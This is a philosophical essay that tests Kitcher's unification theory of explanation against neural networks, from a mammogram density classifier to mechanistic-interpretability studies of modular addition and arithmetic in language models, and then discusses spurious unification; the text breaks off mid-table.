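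The mammogram program estimates how dense breast tissue is, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Lehman, Yala, Schuster and colleagues described it in *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning* (2019). They trained it on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women to reproduce the original radiologist's choice among four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense), and tested it on 8,677 other mammograms. It agreed with the experts on 77% of the test images. When eight radiologists used it on 10,763 mammograms in ordinary practice, they agreed with it 90% of the time. According to RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, radiologists at the hospital accept or reject the program's answer. Seeing that answer first may have raised the 90% figure.

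The program is a ResNet-18, a standard eighteen-layer image classifier. Erasmus and colleagues explain it in four ways. On Hempel's deductive model, the premises state the weights, the connections, the pixel values and the rule that the program outputs the most probable category, and the conclusion states which category it output. On Hempel's model for events that are merely probable, the training procedure and training images explain why the program is usually right. On Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model, we trace the signals from the image through the layers to the output. The new mechanists, a more recent group, would describe the parts (nodes and layers) and what each does. None of these accounts limits how many weights, signals or parts an explanation may mention.

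Erasmus and colleagues are generous in calling the weights "law-like". The weights record how one training run turned out, so they are more like the accidental fact that every member of the Greensbury School Board is bald than the law of gravitation. This doesn't affect the later argument, because Kitcher doesn't require a law among the premises. Erasmus and colleagues also accept that their thesis allows many bad explanations. In their view, what people lack when they face a network is understanding, which depends partly on the person.

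### Prasetya's reply

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), agrees with them about all four accounts but points out that they left out Kitcher's. He argues that complexity matters on Kitcher's account because a set of patterns explains more if it yields a wider range of conclusions, and less if it needs more kinds of premises.

He then grades the mammogram program. It does well on stringency, because only numbers that correspond to pixels may replace the dummy letters. It does badly on coverage, because it classifies only breast tissue. It also does badly on economy, because he treats the information about every node and connection as premises, and such a network has "a huge number" of them. He concludes that the program gives no unifying explanations unless someone can derive the weights from a smaller set of principles, and he thinks the same is true of AI systems in general.

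Prasetya's complaint about coverage seems to address a different question from the one Erasmus and colleagues asked. They wanted to explain the program's outputs, while Prasetya treats the program as the theory and asks whether it unifies phenomena as Newton's mechanics does. The program is certainly narrow as a theory of the breast. But if its outputs are the phenomena, a single argument pattern yields 10,763 conclusions from the clinical trial alone, and Kitcher measures coverage by the number of conclusions. Prasetya could answer that these conclusions are all much alike, and that coverage should depend on how many *kinds* of phenomena a pattern reaches. That may well improve on Kitcher's measure, but it requires a way of counting kinds, which neither Prasetya nor Kitcher provides.

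### Eleven million premises or one pattern

Lehman and colleagues didn't publish the number of weights in their program, but it can be estimated. A ResNet-18 that sorts images into 1,000 categories has 11,689,512 weights, according to PyTorch's *resnet18*, the documentation for a widely used version of the design. The network's last layer uses 513,000 of those weights to turn 512 numbers into a score for each category. With four categories, that layer needs only 2,052 weights, so the total falls to 11,178,564.

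This is the number of premises if each weight gets one. There are far more if each connection gets one, because most of the layers are *convolutional*, meaning they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The first layer uses its 9,408 weights at 12,544 positions, which makes about 118 million connections. The whole network has about 1.8 billion. So the number of premises can grow more than a hundredfold without any change in the program.

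The weights can also go into the argument in another way. Here is a schematic argument for any ResNet-18 with four categories:

1. Network N is a ResNet-18 with weights W.
2. Image I has pixel values X.
3. A ResNet-18 calculates its scores from its weights and the pixel values by the function F.
4. N gives I the scores S.
5. N assigns every image to the category with the highest score.
6. N assigns I to category C.

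F is the fixed arithmetic of the eighteen layers, written out once. The filling instructions replace W with a list of 11,178,564 numbers, X with the pixel values, S with four scores and C with the name of a category. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 are premises. Line 4 follows from lines 1 to 3 by arithmetic, and line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5.

Suppose that a hundred hospitals each train their own ResNet-18 on their own mammograms. The count then depends on how we write the weights:

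| How we write the weights | Premises in a pattern | Patterns for one network | Patterns for a hundred networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One premise for each weight, with its value fixed | about 11.2 million | 1 | 100 |
| One premise for each weight, with a dummy letter for its value | about 11.2 million | 1 | 1 |
| One dummy letter for the whole list | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Prasetya seems to mean the top row, since the only dummy letters he mentions are the ones that pixel values replace. Even in that row, one network needs only one pattern. His huge number is the number of premises, but Kitcher counts patterns.

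Kitcher's text gives Prasetya some support. When Kitcher introduces unification, he considers seeking the best trade-off between few premises and many conclusions, and writes, "Something like this is, I think, correct". But on the next page he replaces premises with patterns, and his definition of unifying power doesn't include the number of premises. Prasetya also quotes Kitcher's remark that reusing the same patterns reduces "the number of types of facts" we have to accept as brute. The word "types" weakens the point, because eleven million facts about connection strengths are arguably all of one type.

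Kitcher's examples favour treating a network's weights as fillings. One, which he names after the chemist John Dalton, explains why a compound of two elements always contains them in the same proportion by weight. The pattern has three lines: the compound has the formula XₚYᵩ, the atomic weights of the elements are x and y, and so the ratio is px to qy. Water has two hydrogen atoms of weight 1 for each oxygen atom of weight 16, so the ratio is 2 to 16, or 1 to 8. Early chemists couldn't derive the atomic weights from anything deeper, yet Kitcher lets numbers replace x and y and counts a single pattern for all such compounds. His later genetics patterns need more numbers. One has a number for every pair of gene positions, giving the chance that the genes there pass to offspring together, so a hundred positions would need 4,950 numbers.

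Kitcher says a derivation fits a pattern only if it has the same number of lines as the schematic argument. This condition could prevent two networks from sharing a pattern. If every weight has its own line, the mammogram program and the 1,000-category version can't share one, because their derivations differ by about half a million lines. They can share one if a single letter stands for the whole list of weights, with small changes to allow for more categories. Kitcher applies the condition loosely himself, since some lines in his genetics patterns end with an instruction to continue for every cross in the family tree.

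Prasetya foresaw something like this in a footnote, where he says that anyone can turn many premises into one by joining them with "and", and that this "gerrymandering" won't convince a neutral reader. Writing W for eleven million numbers does look similar, since anyone who accepts line 1 still has to accept every number as a brute fact. But Dalton's pattern has the same feature on a small scale, and Kitcher doesn't say how long a list of fillings can be. So Prasetya's complaint about the brute facts is a good one, but the number of patterns doesn't reflect it. It is also unclear whether a pattern that accepts any list of weights is still stringent.

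### Explanations outside the best set

In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) granted, without questioning how Prasetya counted, that a description of one network may add many premises and yield few conclusions. They replied that such a description is still an explanation, even if an unimpressive one. On their reading of Kitcher, the derivations in E(K) advance understanding most, but derivations from less unifying sets also explain, though less well.

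Kitcher's text contradicts Erasmus and Brunet. He writes that a derivation "must belong to the explanatory store" to count as an acceptable ideal explanation. Their confusion may come from the word "acceptable", which he also uses for the much weaker condition that a derivation must meet to be a candidate for the store. They also cite his statement that the store contains only deductive arguments, but this doesn't imply that every deductive argument is in the store and therefore explains.

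On their reading, Kitcher would also lose his answer to the flagpole problem. He argues that the best set leaves out the derivation of the pole's height from its shadow, because sets that include it unify our beliefs less well. If derivations from those sets also explain, then the shadow explains the pole's height, and the spell explains why the salt dissolved.

Kitcher allows an answer to a why-question to be only part of a derivation in E(K), which is why we can explain something in a sentence. He also allows an answer to use a pattern that isn't in the store yet, if people who understood the pattern would rationally add it. But either way, the answer must draw on the present store or an improved one, and merely deriving a conclusion from our beliefs isn't enough.

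The reply works better against Prasetya, who says that explanation comes in degrees on Kitcher's account and that any cut-off would be arbitrary. If so, a low degree of explanation is still some explanation, and he needs a further argument to show that the mammogram program falls below every reasonable cut-off. The reply also suits the proposal to grade simulations.

Erasmus and Brunet could have offered a stronger defence by arguing that the derivation from the weights may well belong to E(K). Suppose K includes the statement that the program classified a certain mammogram as dense. If no other valid argument from accepted premises leads to that statement, a set of arguments that includes the derivation covers more than a set without it. Including the derivation adds one pattern, which seems worthwhile because the same pattern covers every other mammogram the program has classified.

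A surrogate that matches the program on 95% of images can't replace it, because the surrogate's derivations would need the false premise that the two always agree. Until someone finds a shorter derivation that is also exact, Kitcher's account gives no clear reason to reject the long derivation.

### A method is not yet a pattern

Erasmus and Brunet's other answer is that Kitcher's account applies to theories, so we should look for unification in AI research as a whole. They say researchers already use the same methods on many different systems, though there may be no Newton or Darwin of AI. They mention the ResNet-18 design, which researchers have used for many image tasks; gradient descent, the usual way of training a network; and approximating a network with a decision tree.

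The shared design is a fair example, since it supplies the fixed function F in the pattern above. Gradient descent can also work as a pattern. In its simplest form, each step of training changes every weight w by the rule

new w = old w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the error would rise when a weight increased, the rule makes the weight smaller. As a description of what happened in training, the rule lets us derive the final weights from the starting weights, the training images with their labels, and the order in which the program processed them. The list W then becomes a conclusion instead of a premise. Kitcher calls this kind of improvement *explanation extension*, and it is what molecular biology did for Mendel's assumption about which genotypes produce which traits.

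The extension leaves one longer pattern and, if each brightness value in the training images counts as a premise, many more premises. In that case, it would not give Prasetya the smaller set of principles he asked for. The rule is short, but deriving some eleven million weights would also take all the training images. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size that PyTorch's version uses, 41,479 mammograms contain about 2.1 billion brightness values.

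Fitting a decision tree is different because the method is a set of instructions, whereas a derivation is a sequence of statements. Only the finished tree can explain something, and trees for different networks may have nothing in common. A tree for a bank's network might test income and age, while a tree for the mammogram program would have to test something about the image. Using the same method on both produces two sets of patterns, and the shared method doesn't unify them, just as a microscope doesn't unify the thousands of explanations biologists use it to find.

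We could try to turn the method into an argument: This tree agrees with the network on 95% of inputs. The tree assigns this input to category C. Therefore, the network probably does too. The argument has the same form for every network, but it isn't deductively valid, and Kitcher allows only deductive arguments in the explanatory store. Like Friedman's barometer, it also gives us a reason to expect the output but doesn't explain it.

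In their earlier paper, Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to get another, more understandable one. A method of interpretation is therefore neither the explanation it starts from nor the one it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of networks, draw a similar distinction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as a practice of producing explanations. In *Evaluating explanations* they write that it has many "explanation-generating methods" but no universal way of evaluating what these methods produce.

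Some methods even make explanations less unified. Erasmus and colleagues describe a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |x|. One way to make it easier to understand is to explain only its output for positive numbers, which is x. This *local* interpretation is simpler because it covers less. To cover negative numbers as well, we need a second rule, −x, so we end up with two patterns instead of the single pattern |x|.

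Decision trees can have the same effect on a larger scale. Erasmus and colleagues report that trees fitted to useful networks tend to be very large. If each route through a tree is a pattern, a tree with twenty yes-or-no questions along every route has 1,048,576 patterns. Pruning the tree lowers the count but usually makes it a worse match for the network. A method could still help to unify the field if it kept finding the same few patterns in different networks, but its popularity doesn't show that it does.

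Erasmus and Brunet also appeal to Kitcher's footnote about connectionism, which they read as hinting at the role of networks in unification. They add that interpretability methods "help streamline the explanatory machinery", echoing the footnote's last words. But Kitcher wanted others to streamline the machinery of his own account. He thought that connectionist work might replace logical derivation as a way of saying what it is to use the "same way of thinking again and again". His suggestion concerns how to describe patterns, and it doesn't make every method for studying networks a pattern.

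The suggestion does affect how patterns are counted, however. If a pattern need not be a sequence of sentences, a calculation that a network reuses on many different inputs might count as a pattern. The number of patterns would then depend on which calculations the network developed in training, so two networks of the same design could have different numbers of patterns. Freeborn (2026) makes a similar reply to both sides in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*.

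## Counting the patterns in networks that do arithmetic

We can't count the calculations that a network reuses unless we know what they are, and for most networks nobody knows. Freeborn's main example is an exception: a small network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how it does this.

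### Addition by rotation

This kind of addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten is three, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. With 113 in place of 12, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network is a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind language models, with about 227,000 weights, judging by the sizes of its parts. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 61 comes after 60.

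Training ran for 40,000 passes through the training pairs. In the first 1,400 or so, the network memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. Over the next 8,000, a general method formed alongside the memorised answers, but accuracy on the test pairs did not visibly improve. *Weight decay*, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then removed the memorised answers by about pass 14,000, and test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

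The general method uses circles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the network places the number a on a circle at k × a/113 of a full turn. Adding b turns the point by a further k × b/113. The network does this at five frequencies and gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where αₖ is the strength of each frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

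Take 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves 17. At frequency 14, the number 60 sits at 60 × 14 = 840 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which is seven full turns and 49 steps. The number 70 sits at 76. Together they make 125 steps, or one full turn and 12 steps, and 17 also sits at 12. But the wrong answer 25 sits at 11, right next to it. The other frequencies are needed to keep the two apart:

| Frequency | Position of 60 | Position of 70 | Position of the sum | Position of 17 | Position of 25 | Cosine for 17 | Cosine for 25 |
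|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 49 | 76 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 66 | 77 | 30 | 30 | 84 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 87 | 45 | 19 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 34 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 33 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 1 | −0.418 |

With equal strengths, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

The evidence for this account is good. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and the network does slightly better when the formula's scores replace its own. Deleting the five frequencies from the scores makes the network do no better than guessing, while deleting all the others improves its performance. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

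### Five explanations of the same answers

We take the phenomena to be the finished network's outputs, one for each of the 12,769 pairs. The network gets all the training pairs right, and it must get all the test pairs right too, because its average loss on them is 0.00000024. The loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the network's output is wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. A single mistake among some 8,900 test pairs would make the average about three hundred times higher than it is.

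The rotation method goes into Kitcher's format like this:

1. Network N scores every candidate answer to a + b by the cosine formula, with frequencies k₁ to kₙ and strengths α₁ to αₙ, apart from a remainder too small to change which candidate wins.
2. The candidate that makes a + b − c a multiple of P scores highest.
3. N outputs the candidate with the highest score.
4. N outputs the remainder of a + b after division by P.

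The filling instructions replace P with a prime number, the k's with whole numbers below P and the α's with positive numbers. Lines 1 and 3 are premises, line 2 follows from line 1 by the properties of cosines, and line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3.

Some rival explanations use the raw weights or a table of answers. The table can take several forms, and two of the versions below cover only the pairs that the network memorised.

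| Explanation | Outputs covered | Patterns | Numbers in the premises | Answers the patterns allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised pairs, one pattern for each pair | about 3,830 | about 3,830 | about 3,830 | only the actual ones |
| Memorised pairs, one pattern for each first number | about 3,830 | 113 | about 3,830 | any |
| Full table as a single pattern | 12,769 | 1 | 12,769 | any |
| Weights | 12,769 | 1 | about 227,000 | any that the design can produce |
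| Rotation | 12,769 | 1 | 10, plus the number 113 | only correct remainders |

Sometimes we can rank two explanations without deciding how much each of Kitcher's criteria matters. One explanation *dominates* another if it is at least as good on coverage, stringency and paucity, and better on at least one. The rotation account is better than the second row on all three, because it covers more than three times as many outputs with one pattern instead of 113, and it allows far fewer answers. It also dominates the full table and the weights. All three tie on coverage and number of patterns, but the rotation account is more stringent. The table pattern would fit any set of 12,769 answers, and the number of such sets has 26,216 digits, while the rotation pattern yields only one set, whatever frequencies we put into it.

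This agrees with common sense, but dominance doesn't always give a ranking. The first row is a list of unconnected facts, which makes it the worst explanation in the table, but the rotation account doesn't dominate it. A pattern that allows only one argument is as stringent as a pattern can be, so the list does better on stringency. We need to weight the criteria to rank the list last, though almost any sensible weighting would do so.

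A harder conflict arises if we also want to explain the scores. The network gives 113 scores for each pair, or 1,442,897 in all. The weights yield all of them exactly, while the rotation formula only approximates them. The weights therefore cover more conclusions, but the rotation account is more stringent, and Kitcher's criteria don't specify how much stringency to give up for a million more conclusions. Someone who wants to know how the network adds will probably not care about the last decimal places, but that preference comes from their interests, not from Kitcher's criteria.

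The large difference in the numbers column plays no part in the ranking, although a measure based on description length would reflect it.

The rotation account is one pattern and not five because the five frequencies are fillings for the same formula. They would not be independent as separate patterns either, because any one of them picks out the right answer in exact arithmetic. The actual network still needs all five to answer confidently, and deleting any of them raises its loss considerably.

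### One pattern for many networks

Nanda's five networks can share the rotation pattern if we let the number of frequencies vary between networks. Other networks that do the same task are harder to fit to this pattern.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. In some networks they used the usual *attention* mechanism, so training could determine how much the network drew on each input. In others they fixed attention to draw on both inputs equally. They concluded that the first kind adds angles, a method they called the clock, and that the second uses a different method, which they called the pizza.

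A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. This weakness shows up as an extra factor in the scores:

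clock score = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

pizza score = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, while three circles together gave it for 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

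Many networks seemed to use neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clean circles by Zhong's strict measure, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. However, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity and lists seven studies that found it.

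Two papers from 2025 propose different ways to unify the methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the clock and the pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm, by which they mean a template that leaves the details open. Their template resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, though the groups have blurred edges, and the right answer is the candidate the groups have in common. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number we divide by). McCracken and colleagues found this structure in transformers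 and in simpler networks, with one to four layers.

The template reduces two patterns to one, but it is less stringent than either. The clock pattern implies that the score of the right answer does not depend on the difference between a and b, while the pizza pattern implies that it does. A template loose enough to cover both cannot imply either result, so it also loses coverage if the phenomena include the trouble with opposite numbers.

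Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and claim that there was only ever one method. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong's team had published and looked at the signals entering the neurons after the attention layer. In the supposed clock network, these signals formed the same disc as in the pizza network. They argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. If they are right, the count falls from two to one without any loss of stringency, because one of the patterns was a mistake.

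Some of this unity still depends on how finely we classify. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put in the same class as the disc because the disc is a projection of the torus. Zhong's two networks also differed a lot in how much their final scores depended on a − b, so a pattern that covers both has to allow for that difference.

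The count also depends on the language used to describe the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that multiplies, again with remainders after division by 113. When it is described using the waves that suit addition, the network seems to use nearly every frequency, and earlier researchers thought its method was harder to interpret. But every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is the remainder of 3⁸, so their product has the same remainder as 3¹², which is 2. When the numbers are reordered by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, and it turns out to multiply by adding exponents. One longer pattern could therefore cover both addition and multiplication, but nobody could have found it by counting frequencies in the original description.

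### Heuristics or trigonometry in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that they do it with a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to other features of the numbers, such as whether the first one is even. Each neuron changes the scores only slightly, but together they give 158 the highest score.

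For each of the four basic operations, Nikankin and colleagues took the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, 3,200 in all, and compared them with a list of simple rules. A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly. By this test, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. On the problems a rule covered, deleting all the neurons that matched it lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The team got similar results for Llama3-70B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

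It is hard to say how many patterns this makes, because the count depends on what we treat as one pattern. The rules for addition come in four types: a number lies in a range, leaves a certain remainder when divided, has certain digits, or equals the other number. The remainder type alone includes 83 rules, and each can apply to the first number, the second or the result, which makes 249. If every neuron is a pattern, there are about 2,900. But we can also write the whole bag as one pattern, in which each neuron responds to its conditions and adds to the scores of certain answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The list of neurons is then a long filling for that pattern, like the list of weights in the mammogram program.

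In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B compute the 10,000 sums a + b where a and b run from 0 to 99, and found a method much more like Nanda's rotations. These models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle for 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle for 2 tracks whether the number is even. In GPT-J, attention carries the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt, the middle layers combine them into a helix for a + b, and the later layers turn that into an answer.

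To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then restored its internal state for the original number. Substituting the fitted helix for the real state produced 86% of the effect. The account also covers some of GPT-J's mistakes. Nearly three quarters of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, and answers 10 apart occupy the same position on three of the four circles.

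Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Their evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, and they acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses.

The two accounts may be describing many of the same neurons, even though one has a single method and the other has thousands of heuristics. One account treats a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 as following a digit rule, and the other treats it as reading the circle for 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

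The trigonometric account is also less economical than it sounds. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe 4,587 neurons in GPT-J with a single formula, but the formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 in total. Even then, the fitted neurons achieve only about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The formula does count as one pattern, but that count leaves out the variation in the numbers used to fill it in.

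The two teams also explain different phenomena. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave GPT-J no instructions, and it got 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and instructed the model to output only a number, and it got 80.5% right. They also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, so their helix may not apply to many of the other team's sums. We can't rank the two accounts on Kitcher's criteria until someone applies both to the same problems.

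Both accounts may well be right, since *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact calculation can coexist in one model. A full explanation would then need the patterns for both. There may be other patterns too, since *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Baeumel and colleagues in which models use separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds.

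An argument pattern can also become more valuable by covering more tasks. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for questions about hours, months and weekdays. The evidence includes probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from a model's internal state. The probes were fitted only on addition, but they detected similar wave patterns in the other three tasks. If Llama uses the same method for all four, the argument pattern covers more tasks without increasing the number of patterns.

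### When networks become unified

Freeborn uses Nanda's network and the bag of heuristics to argue that networks are patchworks by default. A large network can fit the same data piecemeal in many ways, and training tends to find piecemeal solutions first because it makes small adjustments. Once a patchwork gives the right answers on the training data, the training objective doesn't favour replacing it. A unified mechanism usually forms only if something else favours simplicity and the subject matter has a simple rule that the network can represent.

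Nanda's network met both conditions, since weight decay favoured simplicity and addition with remainders has a simple rule. Freeborn argues that a language model is under no such pressure to simplify its arithmetic in particular. It is like a student who has memorised many separate sums and can't use 7 + 5 to work out 8 + 5.

Results from the small networks support the first half of the argument. Nanda and colleagues found that the networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar constraint. With enough training data, however, the networks improved on the training and test pairs at about the same time, so grokking also depends on the amount of data. Freeborn does not claim that the two conditions are the only ones.

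The half about language models is weaker because it relies on Nikankin's study, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more unified method in two of the same models. Freeborn also suggests, more tentatively, that having a separate symbol for each number helps a network find the rule, and that language models are at a disadvantage because they split numbers into pieces. But the models in Nikankin's study read each number in the problems as a single token (a unit of text), so splitting numbers can't be why they used heuristics.

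*Convergent Evolution* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite. When its models learned addition from scratch, splitting numbers into several tokens forced them to develop circular representations, because each piece of the answer was itself a sum with a remainder. With one token for each number, several strategies worked, and the representations depended randomly on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. So even if we know the task and the design, we may have to examine the trained network to find out how unified it is.

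### Unity in the network and unity in the explanation

Freeborn notes that the network's internal model becomes unified during grokking. But an explanation of the network can be much more or much less unified than the network itself. The list of memorised pairs, with a separate pattern for each, is a fragmented explanation even when it describes the finished network, which adds by one method.

Counting patterns in the weights gives the opposite result. After 1,400 passes the network had memorised thousands of answers, and after 14,000 it had a general method. Both versions fit the same pattern with different lists of weights, so the count stays at one, and a researcher who used only this count would miss the change.

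A fragmented network can even have an explanation as unified as the rotation account. If a network had memorised all 12,769 answers separately, we could explain its outputs with one pattern: the network always gives the right remainder, the right remainder for 60 + 70 is 17, so the network outputs 17. This pattern covers every pair and allows only correct remainders. It works equally well for Nanda's network, where it ties with the rotation account on all three criteria.

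To distinguish the rotation account from the statement that the network always adds correctly, we have to add to the phenomena being explained. Only the rotation account implies that deleting the five frequencies will ruin the finished network's answers.

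## Ways to lower the count without explaining more

Kitcher saw in 1981 that arguments even emptier than the statement that a network always adds correctly might score well on his account. Philosophers call it *spurious unification* when a few patterns cover a great deal but explain none of it. Anyone who grades simulations by counting patterns needs a way to recognise these arguments, because some closely resemble things people do with neural networks.

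### Explaining everything by itself

The emptiest argument derives a statement from itself, as in "p, therefore p". If any accepted statement can replace p, this one pattern covers everything scientists believe. The pattern is easy to dismiss in this form because it barely restricts its instances and so has very little stringency.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, gives a version that is harder to dismiss. He first published the argument in 2007 and credits the construction to Kitcher. From any collection of good patterns, we can pick one, such as Mendel's, and list every conclusion it yields. We can then write a new pattern, "p, therefore p", in which only statements on that list may replace p.

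The new pattern yields the same conclusions as Mendel's. Gijsbers argues that it is at least as stringent. Each conclusion on the list comes from a different way of filling in Mendel's pattern, so Mendel's pattern allows at least as many fillings as the new one. If we replace every other pattern in the collection in the same way, we get a second collection with the same number of patterns, the same coverage and at least as much stringency, in which every fact explains itself.

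Gijsbers measures stringency here by the number of fillings a pattern allows. Kitcher's 1989 essay gives narrower rules, which only compare patterns that are built alike or that differ in how fully they spell out the same steps. Those rules give no way to compare Mendel's six lines with "p, therefore p". This blocks the proof but does little to support the account, since a theory of explanation should rank Mendel's pattern higher.

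Kitcher's own defence, which Gijsbers quotes from the 1981 paper, is to test a pattern by loosening its filling instructions so that any expression of the right grammatical type may replace each dummy letter. If the loosened pattern can yield any sentence, the original unifies only spuriously. Kitcher reasons that the non-logical words in such a pattern are "idling", because they place no real limit on what it can derive. The pattern "p, therefore p" fails the test however short the original list was.

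However, the test only catches patterns whose conclusion is a bare dummy letter. Gijsbers's counterexample is "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon". This pattern passes because, whatever replaces α, the conclusion is still that something is bigger than the moon, so loosening the rules for replacing α can't make it yield an arbitrary sentence. For Nanda's network, the pattern "the network answers c to a + b, therefore the network answers c to a + b" passes for the same reason. If only the correct remainder may replace c, this one pattern covers all 12,769 outputs and restricts the answers as tightly as the rotation account does.

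A defender might object that the copies depend on the original patterns, because nobody can pick out the conclusions of Mendel's pattern without first using it. This objection doesn't apply to the moon example. Its filling instructions can call for the name of any object bigger than the moon, and an astronomer could follow them without knowing how stars form.

Gijsbers also thinks the test excludes some good explanations. Suppose someone asks why a rose is red, and we answer that John planted it and that he plants only red roses. Gijsbers writes this as "α; if α then β; therefore β", which fails the test because its conclusion is a bare letter. This objection is less convincing, because we could also write the argument as "y planted x; everything y plants is red; therefore x is red", which passes. Still, it is odd for a test of emptiness to depend on how we write the argument.

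His argument about ordinary logic is stronger. If we can explain p and we can explain q, we can surely explain "p and q", so the explanatory store has to cover the logical consequences of whatever it explains. There are three ways to arrange this, and none of them works:

- If every valid form of inference is a separate pattern, every collection contains infinitely many patterns.
- If one pattern covers them all ("these statements, therefore anything that follows from them"), it ends in a bare letter and fails Kitcher's test.
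- If logical inferences don't add to the count, then "p, therefore p" doesn't either, and a collection made up entirely of self-explanations has a count of zero.

Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem by scoring the statements we believe instead of counting argument patterns. As Gijsbers explains, they divide these statements into basic ones and ones we can derive from them. An observation raises the score if we can derive it and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. A hypothesis lowers the score unless it follows from more basic ones. Complex hypotheses lower it more than simple ones, and any new hypothesis lowers it by more than a single derived observation raises it.

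They give no exact values, but suppose that each derived observation adds 1 to the score and each simple hypothesis subtracts 2. A hypothesis that accounts for one observation then lowers the score by 1, and one that accounts for twelve raises it by 10. "p, therefore p" adds nothing, because p was already among the premises.

### God willed it

A slightly more elaborate argument is "God willed that p; whatever God wills happens; therefore p". Kitcher's test correctly rejects this pattern. Any sentence can replace p, so the pattern could explain anything, including things that never happened.

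Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, found a version that the test doesn't catch. The "obsessive unifier" is someone so keen on unity that they impose it on a world that doesn't have it. Kitcher's reply, which Roland quotes, is that scientists will notice when no single pattern is true of all the cases, and will use several. But Roland's version doesn't try to replace many patterns with one. It keeps all of them and adds God to each, as in this example about inherited traits:

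| Ordinary pattern | The same pattern with God added |
|---|---|
| Groups G and G′ descend from a common ancestor, G₀. | God willed that G and G′ descend from a common ancestor, G₀. |
| Members of G₀ had trait F. | God willed that members of G₀ have trait F. |
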